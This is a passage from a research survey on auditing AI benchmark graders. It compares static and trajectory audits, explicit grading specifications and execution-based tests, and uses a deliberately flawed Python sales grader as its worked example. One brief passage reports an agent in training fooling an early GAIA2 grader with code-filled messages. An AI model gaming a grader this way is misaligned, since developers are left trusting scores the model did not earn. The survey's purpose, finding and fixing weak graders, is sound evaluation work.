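Seven of the 22 safety and alignment benchmarks account for about three quarters of the affected tasks, so the field's overall figure does not describe a typical benchmark. In the other 15, about a fifth of the tasks are affected. In two of the seven, the auditor flagged 197 of 200 tasks and 115 of 116. Such high counts seem more likely to come from a fault in shared grading code, or from a benchmark that does not fit the auditor's idea of a task, than from a hundred separate mistakes.

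To estimate precision, reviewers examined 56 major issues from static audits. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. For example, they accepted an issue with a question about the kind of building a painting was made for. The answer key gave a royal palace, but the painting was Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, which he made for a convent. They partly accepted a complaint about a task that requires three researchers' names, although its grader checks only two.

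With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% is about 60% to 83%. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in the medical group or the safety and alignment group. There is no direct check of precision for the fields with the highest rates. If 73% held everywhere and each flagged task had one issue, about 19% of all tasks, rather than 25.7%, would have a major defect.

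### Recall against the maintainers' repairs

Wang and colleagues also compared their findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed. They extracted 21 issues from these repairs, leaving out routine changes such as larger memory limits. A trajectory audit found 14 of the 21 issues exactly (66.7%) and 17 at least partly (81.0%).

As they say, these repairs were entirely independent of their own findings, but they were not independent of language models. Buchanan and colleagues, who document their work in the same set of repairs, used a model-based auditor to find candidates. Of the 28 tasks they revised, 14 were newly found in that audit. Defects that no model notices are therefore probably underrepresented in the comparison set, and the true recall may be lower than 66.7%.

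Buchanan and colleagues are cautious about their own figures for the same reason. Their workflow had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final repairs, which the workflow had helped to select. Two strong auditors agreed well on defect type, with a kappa of 0.80, but Buchanan and colleagues note that this measures consistency rather than correctness.

A smaller test gives better evidence on recall, because people also reviewed the tasks that the auditor had passed. Buchanan and colleagues applied their workflow to 34 randomly selected tasks from Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. It flagged 14 tasks, and the Harbor team confirmed defects in 12 of them (86%). It missed three defects in individual tasks that the team found: a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers. If these defects were in three different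 unflagged tasks and there were no other such defects, recall was 12 of 15, or 80%. The workflow also missed two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 tasks.

Giving the judge tools brought only a small gain over BenchGuard's single call. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both systems, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard found 13. Both found 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. BenchGuard's call with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.12 per BIXBench task, a fifth of the average cost of a static audit with Opus 4.7.

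### Reading files and reading attempts

A static audit and a trajectory audit, in which the auditor also reads records of attempts, find partly different defects. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the share of tasks with major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher in the trajectory audit. On average, the static audit also rated 53% of the trajectory audit's major issues as major.

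Wang and colleagues take the overlap as support for static audits. The overlap also means that when the auditor saw only the files, it missed, or rated as less serious, nearly half of the major issues it reported after seeing an attempt. Some faults, such as a changed environment, appear only at run time. However, the static audit found more cases of ambiguous task data and leaked tests than the audit that included an attempt.

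Human reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major issues from trajectory audits of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73% for static audits. The two samples came from different benchmarks, so the trajectory records may not explain the difference.

Dan and colleagues found less overlap. In their static audit, a model compared the files and a person reviewed its flags, leaving 161 flagged tasks. They then had four agent set-ups attempt every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The second method flagged 54 tasks, of which the static audit had caught only 15. Attempts help because the judge no longer has to imagine a reasonable solution that the test would reject when an agent has already written one, as in the vuls task. However, an earlier automated check had already led to many repairs, so the defects easiest to see in the files may have been gone.

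The two audits together missed many gaps. A final review of the whole benchmark added missing requirements to the texts of 94 tasks that neither had flagged. Some of these additions may have been precautions, since a capable agent can often guess an exact name or format.

Audits that start from failed attempts can reveal graders that are too strict but not graders that are too weak, because attempts that a weak grader wrongly accepts are recorded as successes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, had two models review 150 failed attempts and decide whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault.

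### What the findings leave for people to do

The main practical objection to full access is that the judge reports too many findings. Gemini 3.0 Flash produced more than two findings per BIXBench task, although the experts had revised only 17 of the 50 tasks. A developer who discarded every task with a finding would probably lose many sound ones.

Pooling several models makes this worse. Claude Opus 4.6 alone produced 66 findings and matched 13 known issues. The five models together produced 383 and matched 20, so each additional issue came with about 45 more findings, many of them duplicates. Requiring at least three models to agree shortens the list but matches only 11 issues, fewer than Opus alone.

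Of the 383 findings, 272 did not even partly match any expert revision. Tu and colleagues sorted these and judged 24 to be strong candidates for inconsistencies, covering five distinct problems. The rest were mostly scoring complaints that showed no harm, disputes over defensible scientific choices, and requests for information the solver already had.

The models' confidence figures are a poor way to shorten the list. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" when the model gives it a confidence of at least 0.8, even though nobody has verified it. The figures are not calibrated (if they were, about nine in ten findings with a confidence of 0.9 would be real), so a developer cannot predict how many real defects a cut-off will discard.

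More thorough triage takes longer. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers examine the flags on 200 tasks and record the evidence for each verdict. This took 404 hours, about two per task, and the flags on 45 tasks turned out to be wrong. At either pace, the reviewers' time is likely to cost more than the model calls.

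Reviewers also have to decide which file to change. When the text and the tests of a Terminal-Bench task disagreed, the company Z.ai edited the text to state what the test checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test, arguing that the extra text would give away part of the solution. For SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues kept the tests fixed, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures, and discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. An auditor can show that two files disagree, but may not be able to tell from the files alone which one matches what the author wanted to test.

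## The view that the grading rule should be an explicit specification

On this view, task authors should write the grading rule as named fields or logical conditions that state what they mean to check. One shared program then applies the rules of many tasks. A judge can compare a task's fields directly with its text, instead of working out from code which submissions would pass.

### One rule as a script and as fields

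Suppose the author of the sales task has rewritten its text:

"The file sales.csv lists a shop's sales for one year, with the product, the number of units and the unit price in pence for each sale. Write the three products with the highest revenue to top3.txt, highest first. Use one line per product, in the form name,revenue, with the revenue in pounds. Put products with equal revenue in alphabetical order."

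The grader is a short Python script:

```python
import csv
from collections import Counter

sales = Counter()
for row in csv.DictReader(open("sales.csv")):
    sales[row["product"].lower()] += int(row["units"]) * int(row["pence"])

top = sorted(sales, key=lambda name: (-sales[name], name))[:3]
expected = {name: sales[name] / 100 for name in top}
answer = {name.lower(): float(pounds)
          for name, pounds in csv.reader(open("top3.txt"))}

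passed = expected.keys() == answer.keys() and all(
    abs(expected[name] - answer[name]) <= 0.5 for name in expected)
```

The text requires the highest revenue first, but the script accepts any order. It sorts the products correctly but then stores them in a dictionary, and Python ignores order when it compares the keys of two dictionaries. If the correct answer is lamp, desk, chair, a file that lists chair, desk, lamp also passes.

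To find this fault, a judge has to follow the data through the addition, the sorting, the conversion to a dictionary and the comparison, and apply Python's rules for comparing keys. The mistake is easy to miss because the call to `sorted` appears to take care of the order.

Written as fields, the rule that this script applies looks like this:

| Field | Value | What the task text requires |
|---|---|---|
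| Output path | top3.txt | top3.txt |
| Format | name,revenue; one product per line | The same |
| Order | Any | Highest revenue first |
| Tie-break | Alphabetical | Alphabetical |
| Tolerance | 0.50 pounds | Not mentioned |
| Accepted variants | Capital or small letters in names | Not mentioned |

The judge now only has to compare "any" with "highest revenue first". It can also detect two other ways the rule is more lenient than the text, both probably harmless.

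The fields might even have prevented the fault. The author evidently meant to check the order, since the script sorts the products, but left out the check when writing the code. With an order field to fill in, the author would probably have written "highest first", and a correct shared checker would have enforced that order.

### What a judge gains from the fields

Accepting items in any order is right for some tasks, but a judge that finds an unordered comparison in a grading script has to guess whether the task's author intended it. A specification field that reads "Order: any" leaves less doubt because it records the author's choice.

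Omissions are also easier to see in a specification than in a script. If the author never thought about ties, the tie-break field is empty, and the judge can check whether the text leaves ties open too. A Python script without a tie-break has no visible gap, because it would keep tied products in the order they first appeared in the data.

Writing a rule formally can also expose ambiguity in its original wording. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) produced five formal versions of each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine and compared them with a logic solver. For 12 requirements (19%), the versions differed in meaning. Two of the requirements gave air-detection thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200. After clarification, all the versions agreed. This is good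 evidence that the new wording had only one reading, but not that it was the intended one.

Judges may also be more reliable when an error is explicit and easy to verify from the text. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) suggests this, based on a comparison of judges with human experts on errors in generated code comments. The same judges often flagged missing detail where the experts saw no problem. Empty fields could therefore lead judges to flag many harmless omissions, such as a missing tie-break in a task where ties cannot occur.

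A shared checker also reduces the amount of code to review. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, each with its own 80-line grader. Reviewing all the graders means reading 40,000 lines. If a 1,500-line shared checker instead reads an 8-line specification for each task, the total is 1,500 + 500 × 8 = 5,500 lines, and each further task adds only 8. A team could review the shared checker thoroughly and test it on hundreds of submissions, which few teams would do for every separate grader.

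### How well models follow code

The case for fields is weaker if judges can already trace code reliably. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) had models predict the behaviour of 371 programs, mostly solutions to hard contest problems, without running them. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, predicted 93% of final outputs correctly for short runs and 77% for longer ones. Its accuracy was about 65% when it had to give the values of several variables during or after a loop. At the lowest reasoning setting, it predicted 46% of final outputs correctly for short runs.

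Most graders are simpler than contest solutions, but the judge of a grader has to consider every submission that somebody might reasonably make, so one correct prediction is not enough. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports a test closer to this situation, in which models predicted the outputs of 684 short functions, each on its original input and ten altered ones. GPT-5.2 was right on 99% of the original inputs but only 80% of the altered ones, and it was right on every input for just 56% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro was right on every input for 97% of the functions, so not all strong models share this weakness.

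Both models were much worse when the input made the function crash. GPT-5.2 identified the correct error in 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. The prompt asked for an output, which may have led them to invent one. Crashes matter for graders because a submission in an unexpected format can cause one. For example, an extra blank line at the end of top3.txt crashes the script above, so an otherwise correct submission fails.

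Judging a short program against a written requirement seems to be easier, though earlier results were discouraging. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found judges that accepted functions without the null checks that the description explicitly requested. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reported that models often reject correct programs, especially when they must explain the verdict and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the second study with six newer models and corrected many wrong labels. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones. When they also had to explain and fix, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the faulty ones.

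These low error rates weaken the case for fields, at least for short graders. A current judge might well notice the fault in the sales script. However, Farrag used small, self-contained programs, whereas a real grader may span several files and call libraries the judge cannot see. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), which asked models whether programs would ever stop, found that accuracy fell as the code got longer. Fields therefore probably help little with a 15-line script and more with a long grader.

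### An experiment on the two forms

No controlled comparison of judges on specifications and on equivalent code has turned up. It would not be hard to run:

1. Collect sound tasks whose graders consist of fields and a shared checker.
2. Generate a standalone script for each task that implements the same fields. Run both forms on many submissions to confirm that they give the same verdicts.
3. Plant the same fault in both forms of half the tasks, for example by dropping the order requirement or narrowing the tolerance, and confirm again that the verdicts match.
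4. Show the judge the task text with one of the two forms, using a new session each time and the same limit on reasoning.
5. Compare recall and the false positive rate for each type of fault and each length of script.

A third version, the script with comments that state the author's intentions, would help explain any difference. If the comments helped as much as the fields, the benefit would come from stating the intentions, and developers could keep their scripts.

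The experiment could be fairly small, because it tests the judge on every fault in both forms. Suppose the judge catches 15% of the faults only when they are written as fields and 5% only when they are written as code. About 155 faulty tasks would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Specifications already in use

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks' texts and grading rules. The system records the database before and after an attempt and lists everything the agent added, changed or deleted. The grading rules set conditions on that list, each with four fields: the type of change, the kind of record, the values the record must have, and the expected number of changes. A condition for removing one misplaced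 document might read "deleted; file; folder is root; 1".

An attempt also fails if it makes any change that no condition covers, apart from changes to listed fields such as timestamps. This rule makes forgotten conditions easier to find, because omitting a necessary change makes the grader too strict instead of too weak, and the reference solution fails as soon as somebody runs it.

After the models wrote the tasks, human reviewers deliberately made many of the texts vaguer, for instance by removing identifiers. Pysklo and colleagues class 123 of the 224 final texts as moderately or highly ambiguous. The conditions may match an earlier version better than the final one, so a judge of clarity should see the final text.

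Writing conditions separately allows some automatic checks. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) evaluates each condition on the starting state, without a judge, before any agent attempts the task. If a condition already holds, an agent could satisfy it by doing nothing, so the pipeline regenerates or revises it.

Some designs check more than the final state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has six families of checks, including checks on the order of actions, the content of the agent's reply and actions the agent must not take. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, uses five shared functions for 229 of its 231 goals. One of them can compare lists with or without regard to order, a distinction missing from the sales script.

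A specification can also record what evidence each condition needs. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), each condition has a severity ("must" or "should") and a minimum level of evidence, which is either the record of the agent's commands or the delivered result. A model writes these conditions from the task before it sees any submission, so it cannot lower the standard to fit one.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a similar list of evidence before it writes a grader. If nothing on the list could show whether a requirement is met, the agent must declare that requirement unchecked, so a judge can see the gap directly. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the resulting graders agreed with the official verdicts better (a kappa of 0.79) than graders written by the best of seven other agent programs using the same model (0.73). *Veritas* also adds a library of rules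 and a set of writing principles, so the list of evidence accounts for only part of the improvement.

For open-ended work, the specification can be a rubric arranged as a tree. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses such a rubric to grade agents' criticism of software design proposals. Its criteria come from expert reviews and are grouped by topic and weighted by importance. Language models still decide whether a submission meets each criterion, so the tree makes the weights easy to inspect but not the verdicts.

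*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) keeps the tests as code but makes the task text more explicit by adding a list of requirements and the names and signatures of functions that the tests use. Without these additions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved far fewer tasks. The paper attributes the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, although the extra detail presumably also makes the tasks easier. Badertdinov and colleagues have a model generate such interface descriptions from the reference patches, which is cheaper but turns whatever the patch does into a requirement.

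### When the fields and the program disagree

A judge may approve a specification that the program does not follow. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found an example in τ²-bench. According to its description, the tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line checks that the line is active. The code for this check is commented out, so the tool also charges for data on suspended lines.

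To test whether the fault could affect grades, Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 attempts that trigger it. The benchmark's grader passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed all of them once the tool worked as described. None of the reference solutions they examined triggers the fault, so it may have had little effect on published scores. Still, a judge that read only the description would have found no sign of the fault.

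The same specification can produce two different results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a system in which one part correctly enforced a rule about leaks of personal data. Another part stored the same information in a different layout, so it failed to find the relevant field and treated the condition as false. No error message appeared, and the two parts reported different compliance rates.

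The gap also remained after the additions to *SWE-Bench Pro*, where Dan and colleagues still found many tests that enforced unstated requirements. People had written the requirements alongside existing tests, and nothing ensured that the two matched.

A specification that a model derives from existing code may copy the code's faults. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a faulty program. The models wrote a usable specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs, and some specifications followed the faulty program instead. A model that derived fields from the sales script might write "Order: any". If a generator then wrote the task text from those fields, the text, fields and script would all agree, so a judge would find no mismatch between them.

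It is safer to write the fields from the task text and let the shared checker apply them directly, because there is then no separate script for each task that could drift from its specification. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' specifications, each clause can also cite the sentence it comes from, and a program confirms that the quotation appears in the file. A person or a model still has to interpret the sentence correctly.

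Even then, somebody has to test the checker, because its faults don't show in the fields the judge reads. Suppose a judge catches 60% of faults when it reads scripts and 80% when it reads fields (these numbers are invented). If a quarter of all faults are in the checker, reading the fields catches 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the total, the same as reading scripts. Finding the checker's faults by running it takes well-chosen inputs. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects to test their method, it missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the defect, but none of the test calls triggered it.

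Stored answers can also become out of date. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a model writes a program that looks up the right answer in a website's database. The result becomes a simple rule, such as that the reply must include "Reed-Hill Apartments". In a human check of about 30 tasks, 90% could be carried out, but only 76% of the graders gave correct verdicts. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was a database reset that filled the site with different data. The rule still looked fine, but rerunning the lookup program revealed the error.

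### Rules that do not fit into fields

Some requirements are hard to express as fields. One *Agent-Diff* task has the agent delete a misfiled copy of a document, read the correctly filed one, and add a tag to it if it mentions Argentina. Deleting the copy and adding the tag change the database, but reading the document does not, so an agent that added the tag without reading anything would pass. The specification could include a field for required actions, as in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, but checking actions can rule out other valid ways to do the task.

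That has happened with WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of websites. A revised version checks whether some tasks were completed by looking for a particular request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can create the requested forum post without sending that request, so the check would not count the task as completed.

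A practical specification allows exceptions and labels them. *TimeWarp* has a model grade its few subjective goals with a rubric. If a specification has an entry such as "style: judged by a model", a judge at least knows which part of the grade the fields do not determine. But exceptions must stay rare, because once many tasks contain their own code, the judge has to trace programs again.

Adding a new field for every exception creates another difficulty, because the judge has to follow each field's definition. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open-source coding models a programming language with altered rules. The models struggled to apply the rules and relied heavily on patterns from their training. A judge could likewise apply the usual meaning of "exact match" when a checker defines that field to ignore capital letters. A descriptive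 name, such as "match, ignoring capitals", helps.

### Unearned trust and shared faults

A judge may rate a specification too highly because it is neatly formatted. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. On 30 such pairs, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. These were ordinary answers rather than grading rules, so it is uncertain whether formatting would have the same effect when a judge assesses specifications. If it did, the experiment proposed above would show lower recall on faulty specifications than on equally faulty scripts.

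WebArena shows that an explicit grading rule can still be wrong. Its original tasks use checks such as an exact match or a phrase that the answer must include, yet *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected wrong labels on 71 of them. It also counts 176 tasks that only require a phrase and 45 that require an exact match. An agent can pass the phrase check with a long answer that happens to contain the phrase. *AgentOccam* (2024) also reports the opposite problem, in which a more complete answer fails because it does not match the stored one.

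A judge could have found some of these mistakes by comparing the chosen check with the question, but it is unclear how many. In *SLR-Eval*, where agents look for weaknesses in written design proposals and suggest repairs, the best agent scored 0.447 out of 1, and every agent missed 36% of the experts' points. Those proposals concern large systems such as Linux and Kubernetes and are much harder to assess than six fields. Even so, the result suggests that a judge may not notice everything an author has written down.

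Tasks that share a checker also share its faults. *VerifierBench* dropped all 37 of its tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Farrag found a similar fault in the code released with the earlier review study. For MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the code defined the tests but never called them, so a wrong program could pass untested. Badertdinov and colleagues risk the same kind of problem by building a program to read one task's test logs and reusing it for other tasks from the same repository.

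Shared texts carry the same risk. *AgentOccam* points to a WebArena template that asks the agent to draft an email through a contact form but does not specify whether to send it, so every task built from the template has the same ambiguity.

Separate scripts do not avoid such mistakes, because a model that writes 500 graders can repeat the same error in many of them. With a shared checker, correcting the error once fixes it for every task. Trying the checker on a few test cases, such as a skipped test, an empty file, or a correct list in the wrong order, can also expose the error before any task depends on it.

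## The view that graders must be run, not only read

A grader is a program, so a developer can test it by running it on submissions whose correct verdicts the developer already knows. A judge that only reads the grader has to predict what verdicts it would give. Supporters of this view therefore trust the results of a run over any opinion about the code, and they would not use a task until its grader had given the right verdicts on both good and bad submissions.

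Graders written by models often fail such tests. In *Screen2Bench*, Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code rebuild three healthcare applications from screen recordings and write tasks for them. Each task came with a grader and a reference solution made up of clicks and text entries. With Claude Opus 5.5 and no further help, the agent wrote 46 tasks, only 6 of which worked. The reference solution failed in 8 tasks. The grader accepted an incomplete attempt in 27 and a wrong value in 29, and most of these tasks had both faults.

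One task written without help is to fax documents to an equipment supplier, record the fax in a signed note and clear the patient from a worklist. None of the programmed checks covers the note, so an attempt without the note can still pass them all. A model grades free text separately, but the test left out that grading, which might have taken points off some incomplete attempts.

Maheshwari and colleagues also tried adding separate agents to review each task and run its grader on correct and incorrect attempts during construction. With these agents, 37 of 40 tasks worked, and no grader accepted a wrong attempt. But the agents' tests resemble the ones used for the final count, so the result provides little evidence about faults that neither set covers.

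Running a grader can also reveal programming errors when its design is sound. For *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of calls to web services, a reviewer tried to construct correct solutions that the finished grader would reject and wrong answers that it would accept, and confirmed each case by running it. All six faults were programming errors rather than flaws in the grading design, so a judge that assessed only the design would have missed them.

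### Four checks on a grader

The sales script above shows what simple checks can find. Suppose the correct answer is lamp (£900), desk (£750) and chair (£600).

| Contents of top3.txt | Correct verdict | Script's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution's output | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Lamp and chair only | Fail | Fail |
| Desk with £700 | Fail | Fail |
| The three products in reverse order | Fail | Pass |
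| The lamp line twice, then desk and chair | Fail | Pass |
| The correct list with a blank line at the end | Pass | Crash |

A developer who tried only the reference solution and an empty file would keep this script. The other submissions reveal the ignored order and the crash described earlier, and they also show that the script accepts a repeated line. This new fault is easy to overlook when reading the code because the script stores the answer in a dictionary, which keeps one entry per name, so the extra line disappears before the comparison.

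**The reference solution must pass.** If it does, at least one submission can pass, and the environment and the grader work together. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, applied this check and the next one to a public collection of 653 coding tasks. In 579 of them, the task loaded, the reference patch passed and an empty patch failed.

**An empty submission must fail.** This check catches graders that accept anything, such as the τ-bench grader that passed an agent for doing nothing. The submission must also fail for the right reason. If the sales script crashed on every file, an empty file would fail too. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a game engine, does not count a failure caused only by a broken test set-up or an unrelated defect.

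**Altered solutions must get the right verdict.** In mutation testing, software engineers introduce a deliberate mistake into a program and check whether its tests fail. For *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large changes to software systems, models helped to produce 1,688 wrong solutions, with mistakes such as an incorrect default value or a missing parameter. The original tests caught 61% of them. Adding tests raised this to 96%, although the figure may be lower for kinds of mistakes that the developers did not think of.

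The number of altered solutions used to test a grader matters. Maheshwari and colleagues describe a task whose grader rejected all 27 simulated wrong attempts. If those 27 were a random sample of agents' mistakes, a grader that accepted one in ten wrong attempts would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all of them (0.9 to the power of 27). But most of the 27 skip one step or change one value, so they are not a random sample.

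Altering a correct solution doesn't always make it wrong. For *AfterVibe* (2026), a model removed about half of each correct code change, and the graders still passed 47% of the results. They passed at most 1% of submissions that contained the old code or code from another task. The 47% may partly reflect weak graders, but some of the deleted code may have been unnecessary. *LoLBench* reduces this problem by requiring each wrong solution to come with the requirement it violates and a concrete case where it behaves differently from the reference.

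A developer can also test whether the submissions are varied enough by altering the grader and checking whether any verdict changes. *VerifierBench* has 4,993 submissions with known verdicts for its 222 tasks. Its developers made 1,410 changes to the graders, for instance by removing a check, and every change altered the verdict on at least one submission. The 222 tasks are those that remained after selection, so this result does not show how often a set of test submissions detects every change at the first attempt.

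**Repeated runs must agree.** A grader's first verdict can be right even if grading leaves behind changes that make the next verdict unreliable. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured the effect of such a fault in τ-bench. The benchmark's grader finds the expected result by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, but it never restores the agent's version. Chen's program graded each attempt again after the session had ended, so the second grading compared the reference solution's result with itself.

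The apparent success rate over 4,320 attempts was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the attempts on clean databases. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. τ-bench's own program uses only the first verdict, so this fault does not affect the scores it reports.

Chen then planted faults in three graders and ran eight checks, including repeated grading and attempts that do nothing. The checks detected 56 of the 63 faults, but none could detect a grader that compares numbers too leniently, as the sales script might with its tolerance of 50 pence.

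### Soundness and completeness

Execution can also test whether an explicit specification is right. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models translate 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications for Verus, a tool that checks programs against logical conditions. Each specification consists of a pre-specification, which defines which inputs are valid, and a post-specification, which defines which outputs are correct for a valid input. Together they form a grading rule without any code for solving the problem.

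Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the problem statement allows, and S the set that the specification accepts.

- The specification is **sound** if S ⊆ R, so that it accepts nothing wrong. An unsound grading rule is too weak.
- It is **complete** if R ⊆ S, so that it accepts everything right. An incomplete grading rule is too strict.

A faithful specification is both, so S = R. The same definitions apply to the pre-specification alone, with sets of inputs in place of sets of pairs.

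Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the four possible faults with a search problem. The input is a sorted list of numbers and a number k. The program must print the first position of k in the list, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur.

| Faulty specification | Type of fault | Test case that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Requires every number to be larger than the one before | Pre-specification incomplete | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
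| Checks only the length of the list | Pre-specification unsound | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| Allows only positions in the list as answers | Post-specification incomplete | Rejects −1 when k is 24, which is not in the list |
| Accepts any position that holds k | Post-specification unsound | Accepts position 3 when k is 20, although the first 20 is at position 1 |

Each faulty specification looks like a reasonable description of a search, and each needs a different kind of test case to expose it. The second and fourth would pass if the test cases included only valid inputs with correct answers.

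The test cases come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Some are official tests, and others are "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break one another's programs. Codeforces had already determined whether each hack was valid and whether the attacked program's output was correct, so its records supply the right verdicts. On average, a problem has 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject.

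Verus conditions are written for logical proof and do not normally run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn them into executable code. For each test case, the system first tries to prove either that the specification accepts it or that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, it runs the executable code.

GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that passed all the "accept" cases for 76.6% of the problems, but its specifications also passed the "reject" cases for only 57.8% of the problems. About a quarter of the specifications that accepted everything they should therefore also accepted something they should have rejected.

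### A judge compared with execution

Agarwal and colleagues then had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. The prompt contained the problem statement, a few test cases and the specification. They excluded 54 specifications that did not compile, which left 527.

| | Execution: faulty | Execution: no fault found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faulty | 142 | 26 | 168 |
| Judge: correct | 49 | 310 | 359 |
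| Total | 191 | 336 | 527 |

The judge wrongly accepted 49 of the 191 faulty specifications (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 others (8%). Its recall in detecting faulty specifications was 74% and its precision 85%. Using it as a filter would have helped, but 14% of the specifications it approved would still have been faulty, compared with 36% before filtering.

Some of the judge's 26 "wrong" rejections may have been right, because the test cases may have missed a fault. The 49 wrong acceptances are firmer evidence, since each of those specifications gives the wrong verdict on at least one test case. The same model wrote and judged the specifications, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. A different or newer model might find more of the faults.

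These results weaken the argument for explicit specifications without refuting it. The specifications were explicit logical conditions in two named parts, yet the judge missed a quarter of the faulty ones. An explicit rule shows what it accepts, but a reader still has to notice that this differs from the problem statement. The contest problems were harder than simple grading rules, such as a list of fields like "Order: any", so a judge would probably do better on those.

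The faults are easy to miss, apparently because a reader can find every condition in a specification correct without noticing that one is missing. One problem requires pairs of numbers with no common factor other than 1, but its specification only checked that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Another problem is to choose four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given formula, but its specification only checked that the sticks formed a rectangle.

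A model that can write a working solution may still be unable to write the grading rule. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification and asked the model to solve them in Python. It solved 153 (82%). A generator may therefore supply a correct reference solution with a wrong grader.

### Testing a grader that uses a model

Some graders contain a language model, so their verdicts are harder to predict from the code. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a grader for a benchmark of everyday smartphone tasks. People wrote a reference list of the actions that change something, such as sending a message, and the grader matches the agent's actions to this list. It compares identifiers exactly, uses a language model to compare free text, and checks order and timing.

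Froger and colleagues tested the grader by altering the reference actions in ways they knew would keep the solution correct or make it wrong, and compared the verdicts. They used these tests mainly to work faster and report no figures for them. They warn that the tests catch only behaviour somebody anticipated, and that altered reference actions may not resemble what an agent would do. An agent in training did fool an early version of the grader with messages full of code.

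They therefore labelled 450 real attempts by hand and compared the grader with a simpler judge, which received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. Here, "positive" means a successful attempt.

| | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's grader | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Model with all actions in one prompt | 72% | 53% | 83% |

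Nearly half of the attempts that the simpler judge accepted had failed, which is good evidence for dividing a verdict into small checks and using a model only for the free text. The grader's recall fell to 89% when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced Llama, probably because Froger and colleagues had adjusted the prompts for Llama. A developer who replaces the model inside a grader should run the tests again.

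### Creating the grader from a run

Chae and colleagues use execution at an earlier stage, to produce the grading rule from the result of the lookup program described above. A coding agent first rebuilds a real website from screenshots, along with a database and a small Python library that the program uses to query the database. A successful run is also evidence that the task is possible.

One task is to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and monthly price of the first. The program searches the listings for that city, sorts them and returns the first entry. Chae and colleagues produced 7,400 tasks on 149 websites this way. On average, each website took 84 minutes and cost $3.60.

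The program queries the database, but an agent has to use the web pages, so a successful run does not show that the pages work. In the human check, the search function worked only 81% of the time and filters 88%, which may explain some of the 10% of tasks that could not be carried out. Maheshwari and colleagues exercise the pages too, by replaying the reference solution as clicks in a browser.

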